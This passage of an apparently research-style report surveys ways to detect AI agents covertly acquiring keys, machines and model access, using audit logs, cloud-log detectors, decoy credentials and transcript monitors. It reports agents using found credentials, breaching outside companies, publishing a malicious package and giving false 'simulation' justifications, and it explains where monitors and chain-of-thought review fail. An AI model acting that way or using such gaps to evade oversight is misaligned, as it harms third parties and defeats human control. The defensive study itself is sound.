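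Anyone who controls the whole table can change a row and recalculate every later hash. *aiAuthZ* therefore lets the operator copy the latest hash to storage outside the system, so that a recalculated chain would no longer match the copy. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the operator of the agents also controls the log, an outsider still has to trust the operator. The log's own keys need the same separation. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors from a store that also held hundreds of other secrets.

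Even a perfect hash chain cannot show that an entry was true or complete when it was written. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* with a harness, the software that runs an agent's model and carries out its tool calls. They made it omit a model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The hash chain passed verification in all 28. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

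Records also lose information when no one tampers with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects a reply that contains several tool calls and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. For this and one similar reason, tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model. Such a gap would break a backward trace and leave no sign that anything was missing.

Reading records more carefully helps little. Dai and colleagues asked models whether records had been altered. One flagged 49 per cent of the altered records and 5 per cent of the untouched ones. Another flagged 85 per cent of the altered records, but also 42 per cent of the untouched ones.

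Comparing the records with a separate ledger of the traffic between the harness and the model worked much better. On runs for which the researchers had fixed the rules in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no alarm on 84 clean records. By contrast, *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a tamper-evident log designed to add less than a millisecond per event, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

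The cloud provider's control plane log already gives the shop a second record of new keys and machines. If that log shows a new key and no session contains a matching tool call, either somebody used the role outside the recorded sessions or the harness lost an entry. If a session includes a key that the cloud log lacks, either the request never arrived or the session's record is wrong. This comparison needs no model of normal behaviour, but it does require that the agent's role cannot switch off or delete the cloud log.

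### Where the trail leaves the company

When the coding agent opens a trial account with an outside testing service, the shop's gateway can record the connection but not what the account does afterwards. Wong and Chen note the same limit for remote models and tool servers, whose internal activity outsiders can't see unless the owners share logs.

In July, OpenAI had the agents' transcripts and Hugging Face had the traces on its own servers, from which it later reconstructed the attack. Neither company had the whole graph, and they could connect their parts only because the agents had left matching traces in both sets of records.

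Passing an audit identifier to outside services, as the IETF draft suggests, would make such matches depend less on luck. The receiving service would have to store the identifier and be willing to share the entry later. With one, PyPI's removal of Claude's malicious package might have led Anthropic to the run behind it. An identifier also reveals something about the customer to the service, so a random number is better than a task description or an engineer's name.

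### Private data and how long to keep it

Logs become more sensitive as they record more detail. Full transcripts can contain source code, customers' data, employees' questions and working credentials, so an agent or intruder could find keys in the log store itself. Wong and Chen's connectors for agent frameworks store only descriptive data by default, not the content. An investigator could trace the spare key using its identifier, the session number and the task number, so the log wouldn't need to include the secret part of the key.

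Deleting logs early protects privacy but can destroy evidence. Anthropic found an incident seven months after it happened, which a company that deleted its records after 90 days could not have done.

As a compromise, *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted content of old entries after a set period but keeps their hashes, decisions and order. An investigator can still verify the hash chain and see that an agent asked for a key and received one, but can't read the words that might have explained the request. The company should therefore choose a period that allows for incidents discovered late. Even after the erasure, a person can sometimes identify short, predictable content, such as an email address, by hashing likely values and comparing the results with the stored hashes.

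### Standards and law

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, standardises the records software keeps of its own activity. It has drafted common names for agents' steps, model calls and tool calls so that companies would not have to translate between vendors' formats. The conventions are still unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has the status "Development", and in May Greptime (2026) found no public date for a stable version. In June the project moved the conventions to a separate repository, which had no official release by 21 August (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). Companies can already use the conventions but should record which version they used. The agent's own software usually writes the record, so common names do not make it independent.

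Besides its consultation on agent identity, NIST published two drafts on related subjects in 2026. According to Zhao, the July draft on AI documentation covers datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work, while the August draft is about evaluation. An international standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, reached its final-draft stage in August, and a European logging standard was awaiting approval in late September.

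Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Companies were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and postponed the duty, as Lewis Silkin reports in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duty now applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to finish their work. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that companies that follow the published standards will be presumed to comply.

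The shop's coding agent probably falls outside Article 12, because fixing a web shop's software is not among those fields. Zhao notes that even for a high-risk system, the article requires logs but does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A company could therefore meet a general duty to log events and still be unable to connect a new key to the task that produced it.

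## Detecting acquisition in cloud and API logs

Detectors for these logs fall into four types. A fixed rule checks a request against a written condition, a baseline compares it with the identity's past activity, and a sequence or graph model examines the steps around it. Any use of a decoy credential is suspicious on its own, because nobody has a legitimate reason to use one.

| Family | Input | Decision rule | What it catches | Typical false alarm |
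|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | One log entry, or several counted together | Alarm if the entry meets a written condition | Forbidden or refused requests, large machines, new administrator accounts | An approved exception that nobody added to the rule |
| Baselines | An identity's past activity and its new request | Alarm if the request is too improbable given the past | A stolen key used from elsewhere, a sudden change in an agent's activity | A new task |
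| Sequence and graph models | A chain of tool calls or a provenance graph | Alarm if the steps, their order or their links depart from learned patterns | Ordinary requests in an unusual order or without their usual cause | A new but legitimate way of doing a job |
| Decoy credentials | Attempts to use a planted key | Alarm at any attempt | An agent or outsider that tries keys it has found | A security scanner that tests the key |

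### Fixed rules

The web shop could raise an alarm whenever the coding agent's role tries to issue a key, or whenever any identity starts a machine with more than 16 processors. Such rules need no training data, and a reviewer can see at once why one fired. A rule about new administrator accounts could have raised an alarm on the day OpenAI's agents created two such accounts on the package server, if the server logged their creation.

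Rules can also check an agent's tool calls before they run. *Introducing Prempti* (2026), from CNCF, a foundation for open-source cloud software, describes a tool that passes each call by a coding agent to a rule engine, along with the command, file path and working folder. Depending on which rule matches, the tool allows the call, denies it or prompts the user to decide. CNCF recommends starting in a mode that only logs the results, so that a company can see what its agents touch and adjust the rules before blocking anything.

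Badly tuned rules produce a huge number of alerts. *Ruling the Unruly* studied two customers of a commercial security operations centre over 390 days. The rules raised about 30 million alerts in that time, and the centre reported 42 incidents. That is roughly 700,000 alerts per incident, although the count includes alerts from rules the centre had switched off for being too noisy. A small minority of rules caused most of the alerts, and most rules never fired.

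The rules that contributed most to finding incidents matched specific, known signs of an attack, such as a particular malicious address. Rules created much more work if they matched a general characteristic, relied on indirect signs, didn't limit repeated alerts, or treated failed and successful attempts alike.

When an agent works from the company's own server, defenders have few known malicious addresses to match, but they can write equally specific rules about what the agent is not allowed to do in its narrow role.

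The exact wording of a search also affects what it flags. *13 million tool calls* describes how the software company Elastic recorded what its developers' coding agents did. A search for file names containing "credentials" also found project and plan files, so the company restricted it to files with exactly that name. Elastic Security Labs, the company's research team, rescores its 1,781 ready-made detection rules every month, partly on how noisy they are.

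Refused requests are among the best events for fixed rules to flag, but they can distract reviewers from requests that succeeded. eSecurity Planet's *AntiFox-Linked AWS Attacks Access Secrets Despite Blocked API Calls* (2026) reports intrusions in which attackers reached production secrets even though AWS had blocked some of their calls. A reviewer alerted to a refusal should check what else the same identity requested.

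### Baselines for each identity

Datadog, a monitoring company, gives the example of an AWS identity that, after 60 days of typical activity, suddenly makes 100 calls to notification and email services. The account's owner may have no rule against using either service. The calls are suspicious only because this identity has not made them before.

A simple baseline detector for the shop's maintenance agent could score each request in five steps.

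1. Collect the agent's requests from the past 60 days.
2. Choose the features to compare, such as the action, the network address and the hour.
3. Estimate the probability of each value from how often it occurred, giving values that never occurred a small probability instead of zero.
4. Convert each probability p into a surprise score, −log₂ p, and add up the scores. A value with a probability of 1 in 16 scores 4, and one with a probability of 1 in 2,048 scores 11.
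5. Raise an alarm if the total passes a threshold. The company sets the threshold using the scores of past harmless requests, so that reviewers can handle the expected number of alarms.

The probabilities behind the next table are invented. The agent often issues keys, seldom starts machines and nearly always works from the same server.

| Request | Action | Address | Hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
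| Issue the approved publishing key | 4 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Issue the unauthorised spare key | 4 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Start a machine for no approved task | 11 | 0 | 3 | 14 |
| Use an approved new backup service for the first time | 14 | 0 | 3 | 17 |
| An outsider issues a key with the agent's stolen credential, at night and from a new address | 4 | 14 | 7 | 25 |

A threshold of 20 catches only the outsider. Lowering it to 13 also catches the unauthorised machine, but it flags the approved backup service as well. No threshold can separate the unauthorised machine's key from the backup service's key, because the features the detector compares are the same for both.

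Adding the scores assumes the features are independent, which is often untrue. If the agent always starts machines at night, for example, a detector that scores the action and the hour separately will overstate how unusual a night-time start is. More complex models can learn such combinations, but they still need a feature that differs between authorised and unauthorised requests.

### Agents that change tasks

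Baselines work well for a script that does the same job every night. They work less well for a coding agent, which may fix a payment error one week and move a database the next, because each new task can require actions the agent has never performed. If each of the 20,000 identities in the earlier example did one harmless new thing a month, flagging every first-time action would produce 20,000 false alarms a month. Checking them at ten minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours.

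In about two months, Elastic logged more than 13 million tool-call events from AI agents on over 1,100 machines. The agents connected to more than 300 tool servers, and 86 per cent of those servers had only one or two users each. A detector that treated servers with few users as suspicious would have flagged most of them.

Agents also routinely read files containing credentials, because projects keep their connection settings there. Elastic suggests comparing each machine with its own history. If a machine normally shows about four such reads a day, 20 in an hour from folders outside the project are worth investigating. This comparison could reveal an agent searching widely for keys, but it would probably miss the agents in Lim and Neo's test, which needed to read only one nearby file to get a colleague's credential.

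Changing the length of the baseline doesn't solve the problem. A long baseline includes tasks the agent no longer does, and a short one omits jobs that run once a quarter. Regular updates keep the baseline current, but they also add any unauthorised activity that nobody has noticed, so repeated improper requests can end up being treated as normal.

A more promising approach is to compare requests within the same kind of task. If the logs include task identifiers, the shop can compare a backup repair with earlier ones, even those done by other agents. The spare key would then stand out if repairs rarely required a new key. This requires enough earlier examples of each kind of task, so it won't work for new kinds.

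### Sommer and Paxson's argument

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson described the underlying difficulty in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They asked why security teams seldom used machine-learning anomaly detectors on real networks, despite years of research and machine learning's success in other fields.

Part of their answer was that learning algorithms are better at recognising things similar to their training examples than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector typically learns only from ordinary activity and treats everything else as suspicious. This works only if its examples cover nearly all ordinary activity, and network traffic varies too much for that, especially over short periods.

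Mistakes also matter more in security. A shop loses little if it recommends the wrong book, but every false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. Even when an alarm is justified, it shows only that something was unusual, and the analyst still has to work out what happened and whether the organisation's policy permits it. Sommer and Paxson called this difference between an anomaly report and a useful explanation the semantic gap.

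They added that researchers had few realistic public datasets for testing detectors. But they did not reject machine learning. They advised researchers to choose a narrow, clearly defined threat, and to find out both how often a detector is right and why it works.

Later research supports their point about the semantic gap and suggests a partial remedy. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) examines how to find unapproved agents on employees' computers. The researchers paired agents with "behavioural twins", the same programs connected to a service unrelated to AI. Two rules based only on processes and connections flagged every twin. A detector that also identified the remote service flagged no twins and found every agent in most runs.

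The test used 12 artificial agents and nine harmless workloads on one computer, so it cannot provide reliable error rates. Even the better detector detected an agent that worked intermittently in only about one scan in three. Still, identity information helped where closer analysis of behaviour could not. For covert acquisition, the comparable information is the agent's task and whether that task was approved.

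Testing remains a weakness. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three methodological pitfalls in every one.

### TraceAegis and sequences of tool calls

TraceAegis, a detector by Liu and colleagues, has a narrow scope, as Sommer and Paxson advise. It learns how one agent normally does one kind of job, then checks the agent's tool calls for departures from that pattern.

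The system starts with past harmless traces, each an ordered list of tool calls. It assigns each tool a level. Tools that have to come early get a high level, and tools whose order can change share a level. It then cuts the traces into short units that run from the highest level to the lowest. A language model summarises similar units as rules, for example that knee or arm pain leads to the orthopaedics department.

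TraceAegis checks a new trace in two stages. If the trace contains an unfamiliar unit, it raises an alarm. If all the units are familiar, a language model checks whether the conditions in the rules hold. Sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department would therefore trigger an alarm, even if the agent called the tools in a familiar order.

Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on two simulated agents, one that recommended clinic departments to patients and one that routed purchase requests at a car manufacturer. Each agent had 1,300 harmless traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces contained malicious sequences that were new to the system, and half contained familiar sequences with something wrong in the content. For comparison, five language models judged the traces without TraceAegis.

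The published precision, detection rates and accuracy are consistent with a test on 300 harmless and 300 abnormal traces per agent, so false-alarm rates can be estimated. The table gives results for the two models that performed best with TraceAegis on the clinic agent.

| Agent and model | Detection rate, model alone | Detection rate with TraceAegis | False-alarm rate, model alone | False-alarm rate with TraceAegis |
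|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, DeepSeek-V3 | 77.7% | 96.3% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Clinic, GPT-OSS-120B | 77.7% | 97.0% | 2.0% | 7.7% |
| Purchasing, DeepSeek-V3 | 75.7% | 93.3% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| Purchasing, GPT-OSS-120B | 49.0% | 93.3% | 2.3% | 6.0% |

TraceAegis found many more of the abnormal traces than the model alone, but it also raised more false alarms in three of the four tests. Across all five models, its false-alarm rate ranged from about 1 per cent to 36 per cent. Without the levels, DeepSeek-V3 would have wrongly flagged about 146 of the 300 harmless clinic traces instead of ten.

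In the purchasing test, TraceAegis detected all 150 unfamiliar sequences with every model, but at most 130 of the 150 familiar sequences with the wrong content. Covert acquisition may often look more like the second group, because an agent that is allowed to start machines can start one in the usual way for the wrong reason.

These false-alarm rates are far too high for the company with ten million sessions a month. A rate of 3.3 per cent would produce about 333,000 false alarms, roughly 350 times as many as one full-time reviewer can check. With ten real cases a month, only about one alarm in 35,000 would be real. Even the best rate, 1 per cent, would produce 100,000, and TraceAegis detected only 86 per cent of the abnormal traces in that test.

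The test was also too small to show that a detector meets such a strict limit. Even if none of the 300 harmless traces had raised an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could have been as high as about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

TraceAegis could still be useful for a small group of agents with dangerous permissions. If the agents that manage a company's keys run 300 sessions a month, a false-alarm rate of 3.3 per cent would produce about ten false alarms, which a person can check in under two hours.

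A test inside a technology company gives some evidence that the method works outside simulations. A security team staged attacks on an agent that searched for software vulnerabilities, and TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 altered sequences. Liu and colleagues do not report how many harmless sequences it flagged, so the share of its alarms that were correct is unknown. The agent also followed a largely fixed five-stage process, from gathering information to writing a report. A coding agent that chooses its own steps would probably give the detector a less stable pattern.

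### Re-evaluations of graph-based detectors

Researchers have done much more work on detectors for the provenance graphs of ordinary computers. In *Sometimes Simpler is Better* (2025), Bilot, Jiang and colleagues rebuilt eight leading detectors in a common framework and identified nine shortcomings that hindered practical use, although recent papers had reported almost perfect detection. They also propose a simpler detector of their own, so they are not entirely disinterested, but a common framework allows a fairer comparison than eight separate tests.

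For *Are we there yet?* (2023), Dong and colleagues asked people in the security industry about such systems. The experts expected the systems to work better than conventional monitoring but worried about operating costs. The study found that academic research had paid too little attention to the load on monitored computers, the memory required on servers and the work of interpreting alarms.

Neither study covers agents' tool calls, and a graph that includes tasks and approvals might support better decisions than one limited to processes and files. But both studies give reason to doubt a high benchmark score until someone has measured false alarms and running costs in ordinary use.

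### Decoy credentials

With a decoy credential, the shop doesn't have to define normal activity. It could put a key that looks real but has no permissions in a configuration file, and have the cloud provider report any attempt to use it. No program needs the key, so even one attempt is worth investigating.

The alarm has to go off when the decoy key is used. Elastic found that agents constantly read configuration files for legitimate reasons, so an alarm every time one opened the file would cause many false alarms. Some will remain, because an engineer may try the key by mistake or the company's own scanner may test whether it is valid. The company can reduce these by keeping a private list of decoys and excluding its scanner from the alarm.

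If the shop puts a different decoy key in each place, it can also tell where the agent found the key. This helps with attribution when several agents share an identity. A decoy placed in only one session's working folder points to that session, even if another agent later uses the key.

Decoy credentials have caught outsiders quickly. *What happens to AWS credentials exposed on AI infrastructure* (CyberDesserts, 2026) reports that six separate operators took planted AWS keys during five days of observation in May and tested them 30 to 105 seconds later. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case from AWS's own network of decoy systems, in which an outsider's AI agent connected to a fake tool server, obtained decoy credentials and tested them within ten seconds. The agent carried out 94 actions in less than 13 minutes, so an alarm at the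 first use of the credentials would have come near the start.

Both examples involve outsiders who were looking for something to steal, and the first rests on only six cases. A company's own agent may never find the decoy, or may find it and leave it alone. OpenAI's agents used many of the credentials they found, so a decoy among those would have had a good chance of raising an alarm. A decoy does not help when an agent misuses its own permissions, as with the spare key.

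Suppose the company's decoys catch three of the ten real cases each month and raise five false alarms. Alarm precision is then 38 per cent, far better than TraceAegis would achieve on the same traffic, but the company misses the other seven cases. Decoys are therefore cheap to add to other detectors but can't replace them.

### What outsiders' attacks left in the logs

Most public evidence about the traces agents leave in cloud logs comes from attacks by outsiders. Elastic Security Labs' *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds* describes an intrusion that used CyberStrikeAI, a framework for carrying out attacks with AI agents. The AWS audit log contained a burst of 56 calls, averaging one every 2.5 milliseconds, which is too fast for a person but possible for an ordinary script.

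The intrusion lasted 16 days and involved eight AWS identities in four accounts. A rule that counts calls per second could detect the burst of calls, but connecting the whole intrusion required evidence from all eight identities. A separate baseline for each identity might have shown only a small anomaly in each. Elastic Security Labs built two detection rules for this activity. Rules written from the record of an attack should detect that attack, so testing them on it would not show how well they work on others.

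*Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes a campaign against more than a dozen organisations between late October and mid-November. In one successful intrusion, the operator obtained private code, stored secrets and administrator control of a cluster of machines. McCarthy and Ramati, who work for the cloud security company Wiz, call such attacks "far from stealthy". Several of Wiz's general rules detected the activity without needing to identify the attacker as an AI agent.

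The agents labelled their own work. They put "pentest", short for penetration test, in resource names and in the software names sent with requests, and they numbered their tasks in sequence. These labels are easy to search for, but a rule that depends on them only works against tools that add them.

Almost every request in the campaign came from a different network address, and one target recorded more than 220 addresses. Blocking known addresses therefore achieved little. A baseline could be more useful, because a program that has always worked from one server would suddenly appear to use hundreds of home internet connections. A company's own agent, however, would still be using its usual server.

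Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, similarly report for Unit 42 that attackers' agents used standard tools but left distinctive traces. These accounts show that logs can reveal fast, wide-ranging activity, but they provide little evidence of how often an agent quietly obtains one extra key.

Security companies also have a commercial interest in their conclusions. Vectra AI's *AWS Compromised by AI Agents in Minutes* observes that most of an intruder's actions would look legitimate in isolation, then calls behavioural detection focused on identities, which Vectra AI sells, "the only viable way" to stop such attacks. The observation is plausible, but it doesn't rule out other methods. Wiz's general rules caught attacks of this kind, and a decoy could catch an intruder who tests stolen keys.

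### Stolen access to AI models

Outsiders also steal access to paid AI models, as they did from the three-person agency. Security researchers call this LLMjacking. An agent could use such access to do more work or run more agents without requesting any machines. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that victims have received fraudulent cloud bills for hundreds of thousands of dollars and that underground markets target credentials for AI models.

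Security Boulevard's *Attackers Used AI to Breach an AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* (2026) describes an intruder who took both model access and machines. The intruder used the victim's credentials to run models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta and Amazon, then failed to start a very large machine for AI work but succeeded with a smaller one, which would have cost $23,600 a month if nobody had detected it. The security company Sysdig found that the intruder had also listed resources in many AWS services.

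Different detectors could catch different stages of the attack. A baseline could flag the sudden survey of so many services. Fixed rules could flag the failed launch, the new machine and the use of models the company had not approved. However, the record of model use may be incomplete if the customer has not enabled invocation logging, which records requests to models on Amazon's Bedrock service. eSecurity Planet's *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes* recommends enabling it and restricting which models customers' identities can use.

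The signs may also appear as seemingly unrelated alerts. In an AWS training scenario, a security team sees failed identity operations in one region, sign-ins without multi-factor authentication, and unusual calls to AI models from another region. Each could be harmless on its own, so the team should check the log to see whether the same credential was used in all three.

Some cases are easy to discover afterward because they produce large bills. But if the shop's coding agent used another team's model key for a few hundred short requests, the cost could fall within the normal variation in that team's spending, so a baseline of total spending would not help much. Restricting the key to that team's program would let the service refuse the requests.

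### Signals from outside the company

People outside a company can see some traces of its agents too. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 experts about using mainly public information to detect AI systems that operate outside human control. They identified 12 kinds of trace and rated how feasible and valuable each would be to monitor. Six are particularly relevant to resource acquisition.

| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
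|---|---|---|
| Doing far more than a task needs, or using great ability for a trivial goal | High | High |
| Network traffic to companies that run AI models | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies of a system appearing elsewhere | Low, but high with regulators' access to data | High |
| Purchasing records, budgets and regulatory filings | High | Medium |
| Activity in public code repositories, including leaked keys | High | Medium |
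| Continuous activity at a speed no person could maintain | Medium | Low |

The agent that scanned DN42 with far more computing power than it needed would fit the first row. The evidence from company logs also suggests that speed is of little value for detection. Bollinger and colleagues note that this kind of activity is easy to mimic, and many harmless programs also run without a break.

Some researchers consider traffic to model providers the most reliable infrastructure signal available now. A highly capable agent has to call a model at every step of its reasoning, and a few cloud companies run most of the leading models. Unusual use of those services could therefore reveal an agent that has obtained access elsewhere.

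This signal has several gaps. Canale and Soulis list relays that hide which provider an agent uses, and models that run locally and produce no such traffic. When somebody uses a stolen model key, the provider sees requests from the victim's account. OpenAI ran both the models and the agents involved in the July compromise, so the agents' reasoning would not have created suspicious traffic to an outside model provider.

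Bollinger and colleagues accept that public information alone cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and they have not tested their signals on real incidents. Cloud companies and model providers hold the most informative records, but they are not the organisations now looking for this kind of AI risk. The researchers therefore propose formal arrangements for sharing data with independent monitors.

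## Using AI models to review agent transcripts

A transcript monitor is an AI model that reads what an agent did, and sometimes what it wrote while reasoning, and flags suspect actions. It can use evidence that cloud-log detectors don't have. For example, the web shop's maintenance agent left matching log entries for its approved publishing key and its unauthorised spare key. Only the transcript for the publishing key contains an engineer's approval for a new key.

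### What the monitor reads

A transcript contains the agent's instructions, its tool calls and their results. The instructions let the monitor compare a request with the task, which a detector working only from the cloud log cannot do. The monitor still needs a statement of what the agent is authorised to do. Anthropic asks organisations that test its unreleased models to give their monitors the scope of each exercise. The shop would similarly tell its monitor that the coding agent may read two keys and start small test machines.

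Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The text may include a doubt that the agent never mentions to the user, such as DeepSeek's note that switching accounts might be risky.

A company that buys its models may not be able to read their full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that Anthropic can return a model's raw reasoning to the customer, while several OpenAI models return only summaries. Google displays the full reasoning in one of its consoles but does not return it to programs that call the model. The company might therefore have to monitor actions and summaries, even though the model's developer can read the full reasoning.

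### Reviewing afterwards or blocking beforehand

An offline monitor reads transcripts after the agent has acted, while a blocking monitor reads each proposed action before the tool runs and can refuse it. Blocking can prevent harm, but the monitor must decide with less evidence. For example, the request for the spare key only looked clearly wrong once an unrelated session had used the key to start machines. An offline monitor could have taken that into account, but only after the machines were running.

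Blocking monitors also differ in what they do after they block an action. In the auto mode of Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, a classifier checks every action that no explicit rule already allows. If it denies one, the agent sees the reason and can try something else. After three denials in a row, the user has to decide. In the auto-review mode of OpenAI's coding product Codex, a second model checks only tool calls that need elevated permissions, then blocks risky ones or asks the user. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a stricter classifier for its evaluations. If a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

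After a mistaken denial in auto mode, the agent may only have to try again, whereas a mistake by the stricter classifier loses the whole run. But even small interruptions accumulate. If a blocking monitor wrongly denies 0.1 per cent of calls and its errors are independent, about 5 per cent of harmless 50-call sessions will have at least one denial.

### OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI published results from a monitor of the coding agents its staff use. The monitor used the company's GPT-5.4 Thinking model to review whole conversations, including tool calls and reasoning. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor had reviewed tens of millions of trajectories, or records of agents' work, in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. None triggered the highest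 level, which OpenAI reserves for rare, serious cases such as coherent scheming.

That is about 200 moderate alerts a month. At ten minutes each, one person could check them in 33 hours, so the monitor did not overwhelm its reviewers. But the number of alerts could be low because little went wrong or because the monitor missed a lot.

OpenAI's best evidence about misses is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. How much this proves depends on the number of reports, since a monitor that missed a quarter of such cases would still flag ten out of ten about 6 per cent of the time. It also depends on which cases employees notice, and they are more likely to report an agent that deletes their files than one that quietly keeps an extra key. The monitor also found incidents that nobody had reported, so the employee reports were incomplete, and comparing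 the two cannot reveal cases that both missed.

Calculating a detection rate from the deliberate tests would also require knowing how many planted cases raised no alert. The absence of alerts at the highest level is even harder to interpret, because it may mean that no agent schemed or that the monitor missed one that did.

### Monitors tested on real incidents

Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught its evaluation incidents. The table covers the first three incidents. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its target, and an internal research model broke into another company's application.

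| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, blocking | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 55% of actions | Denied 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor, with reasoning | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged the incident, but only through the model's reasoning |
| Offline monitor, without reasoning | Flagged about 50% of actions | Not reported | No flags on tool calls or results |
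| Cybersecurity classifiers, actions only | Flagged more than 40% of turns | Flagged more than 40% of turns | Flagged more than 40% of turns |

Anthropic also reports that its new blocking monitors catch the behaviour reliably, but gives no rate for them.

Anthropic judges that auto mode would have stopped two of the three incidents. When the researchers continued the runs after a denial, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company. Mythos 5 often tried something similar, and auto mode blocked it again. These reruns were too few to show how often Mythos 5 would eventually have got through.

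Auto mode did badly on the internal research model, perhaps because its instructions told it not to block ordinary capture-the-flag work and the run looked like such work. A denial rate of 7 per cent would mean 70 denials in 1,000 actions. That might alarm an offline reviewer, but a blocking monitor has to stop the particular actions that cause harm. Auto mode would also have been unlikely to bring in the user. If denials were independent, three in a row would begin at about one action in 2,900, compared with two in seven for Mythos 5. In practice denials probably cluster, which would make such sequences more common.

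Mythos 5's talk of a simulation misled the offline monitor. The monitor did catch the internal research model's incident, but probably only because that model noticed the harm it had caused and wrote about it in its reasoning. Anthropic suggests that the harm may have been hard to recognise from the transcript alone.

OpenAI reports that its current monitor would have caught the early activity in July and paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. If the breach began with the first disclosure of production data, at 04:38 on 11 July, the alert would have come before an agent found the 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested.

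### Why tests in hindsight are weaker

Designers can tune a monitor to recognise incidents they already know about. OpenAI acknowledges that it improved its searches for this kind of behaviour "with the benefit of hindsight". Anthropic likewise built its new blocking monitors after its incidents, to catch sandbox escapes. Auto mode and the cybersecurity classifiers are somewhat better evidence, because Anthropic did not build them for this kind of failure.

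These tests also lack harmless runs for comparison, so they can't distinguish a useful monitor from one that catches every incident by flagging everything. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers come close to flagging everything in this setting. Given the full transcripts, they raised an alarm within the first 7,000 tokens (word fragments), probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise, and they would presumably do the same in a harmless exercise with similar instructions. Even when given only the actions, they flagged many turns from before the models had reached the public internet. Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers or auto mode in its cybersecurity evaluations because they would flag too much.

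There are also few known incidents. If monitors and investigators tend to miss the same quiet cases, catching every known incident is weak evidence that a monitor would catch the others. Testing on new cases, with the monitor and its threshold fixed beforehand, keeps the monitor from being tuned to the test cases, and the test can include harmless runs.

Finally, hindsight tests show when a monitor would have raised an alert, but not how people would have responded. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff investigated a real alert and advised that the evaluation could continue. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags on faulty training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use too long.

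### Relying on written reasoning

The results for Mythos 5 and the internal research model suggest running two monitors, one given the agent's reasoning and one not, and raising an alarm if either flags a run. This would have caught both incidents. It would also raise more false alarms. If each monitor wrongly flags one session in 100,000, the pair will wrongly flag up to two.

In another experiment, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual tool calls, without the rest of the run. The copies were much more likely than the original agent to conclude that the systems were real. A monitor might therefore do better if it judged the tool results before reading the agent's explanation of them, though Anthropic did not test such a monitor.

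Mythos 5's claims that it was in a simulation were a poor guide to its behaviour. Making it clearer that the environment was real hardly changed what the model did, unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic originally accepted the model's stated belief and now thinks it should have been more cautious. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines the separate incident during testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In simulated versions of that incident, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking the people it targeted were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results in other companies' models and warns that such justifications could make monitoring harder. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior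 harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) also reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the model's reasoning is the main clue.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways this kind of monitoring can fail. The reasoning may omit the relevant information, express it in a form that others cannot easily understand, or state it clearly while the monitor draws the wrong conclusion. A better monitor can help with the third problem, but it cannot recover information the model never wrote down.

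Training can affect how much a model writes. The same paper reports that training for monitorability improved it in several settings, though it is unclear how well the gains would survive further training or attempts at evasion. But if training penalises a model for suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave the reasoning out and still take the action. Anthropic tries to avoid training on written reasoning for this reason, but found that a fraction of its runs had done so by accident. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month to overhaul the system, and it has since added technical safeguards. It also modified its blocking classifier for use in training so that models would have less incentive to evade it.

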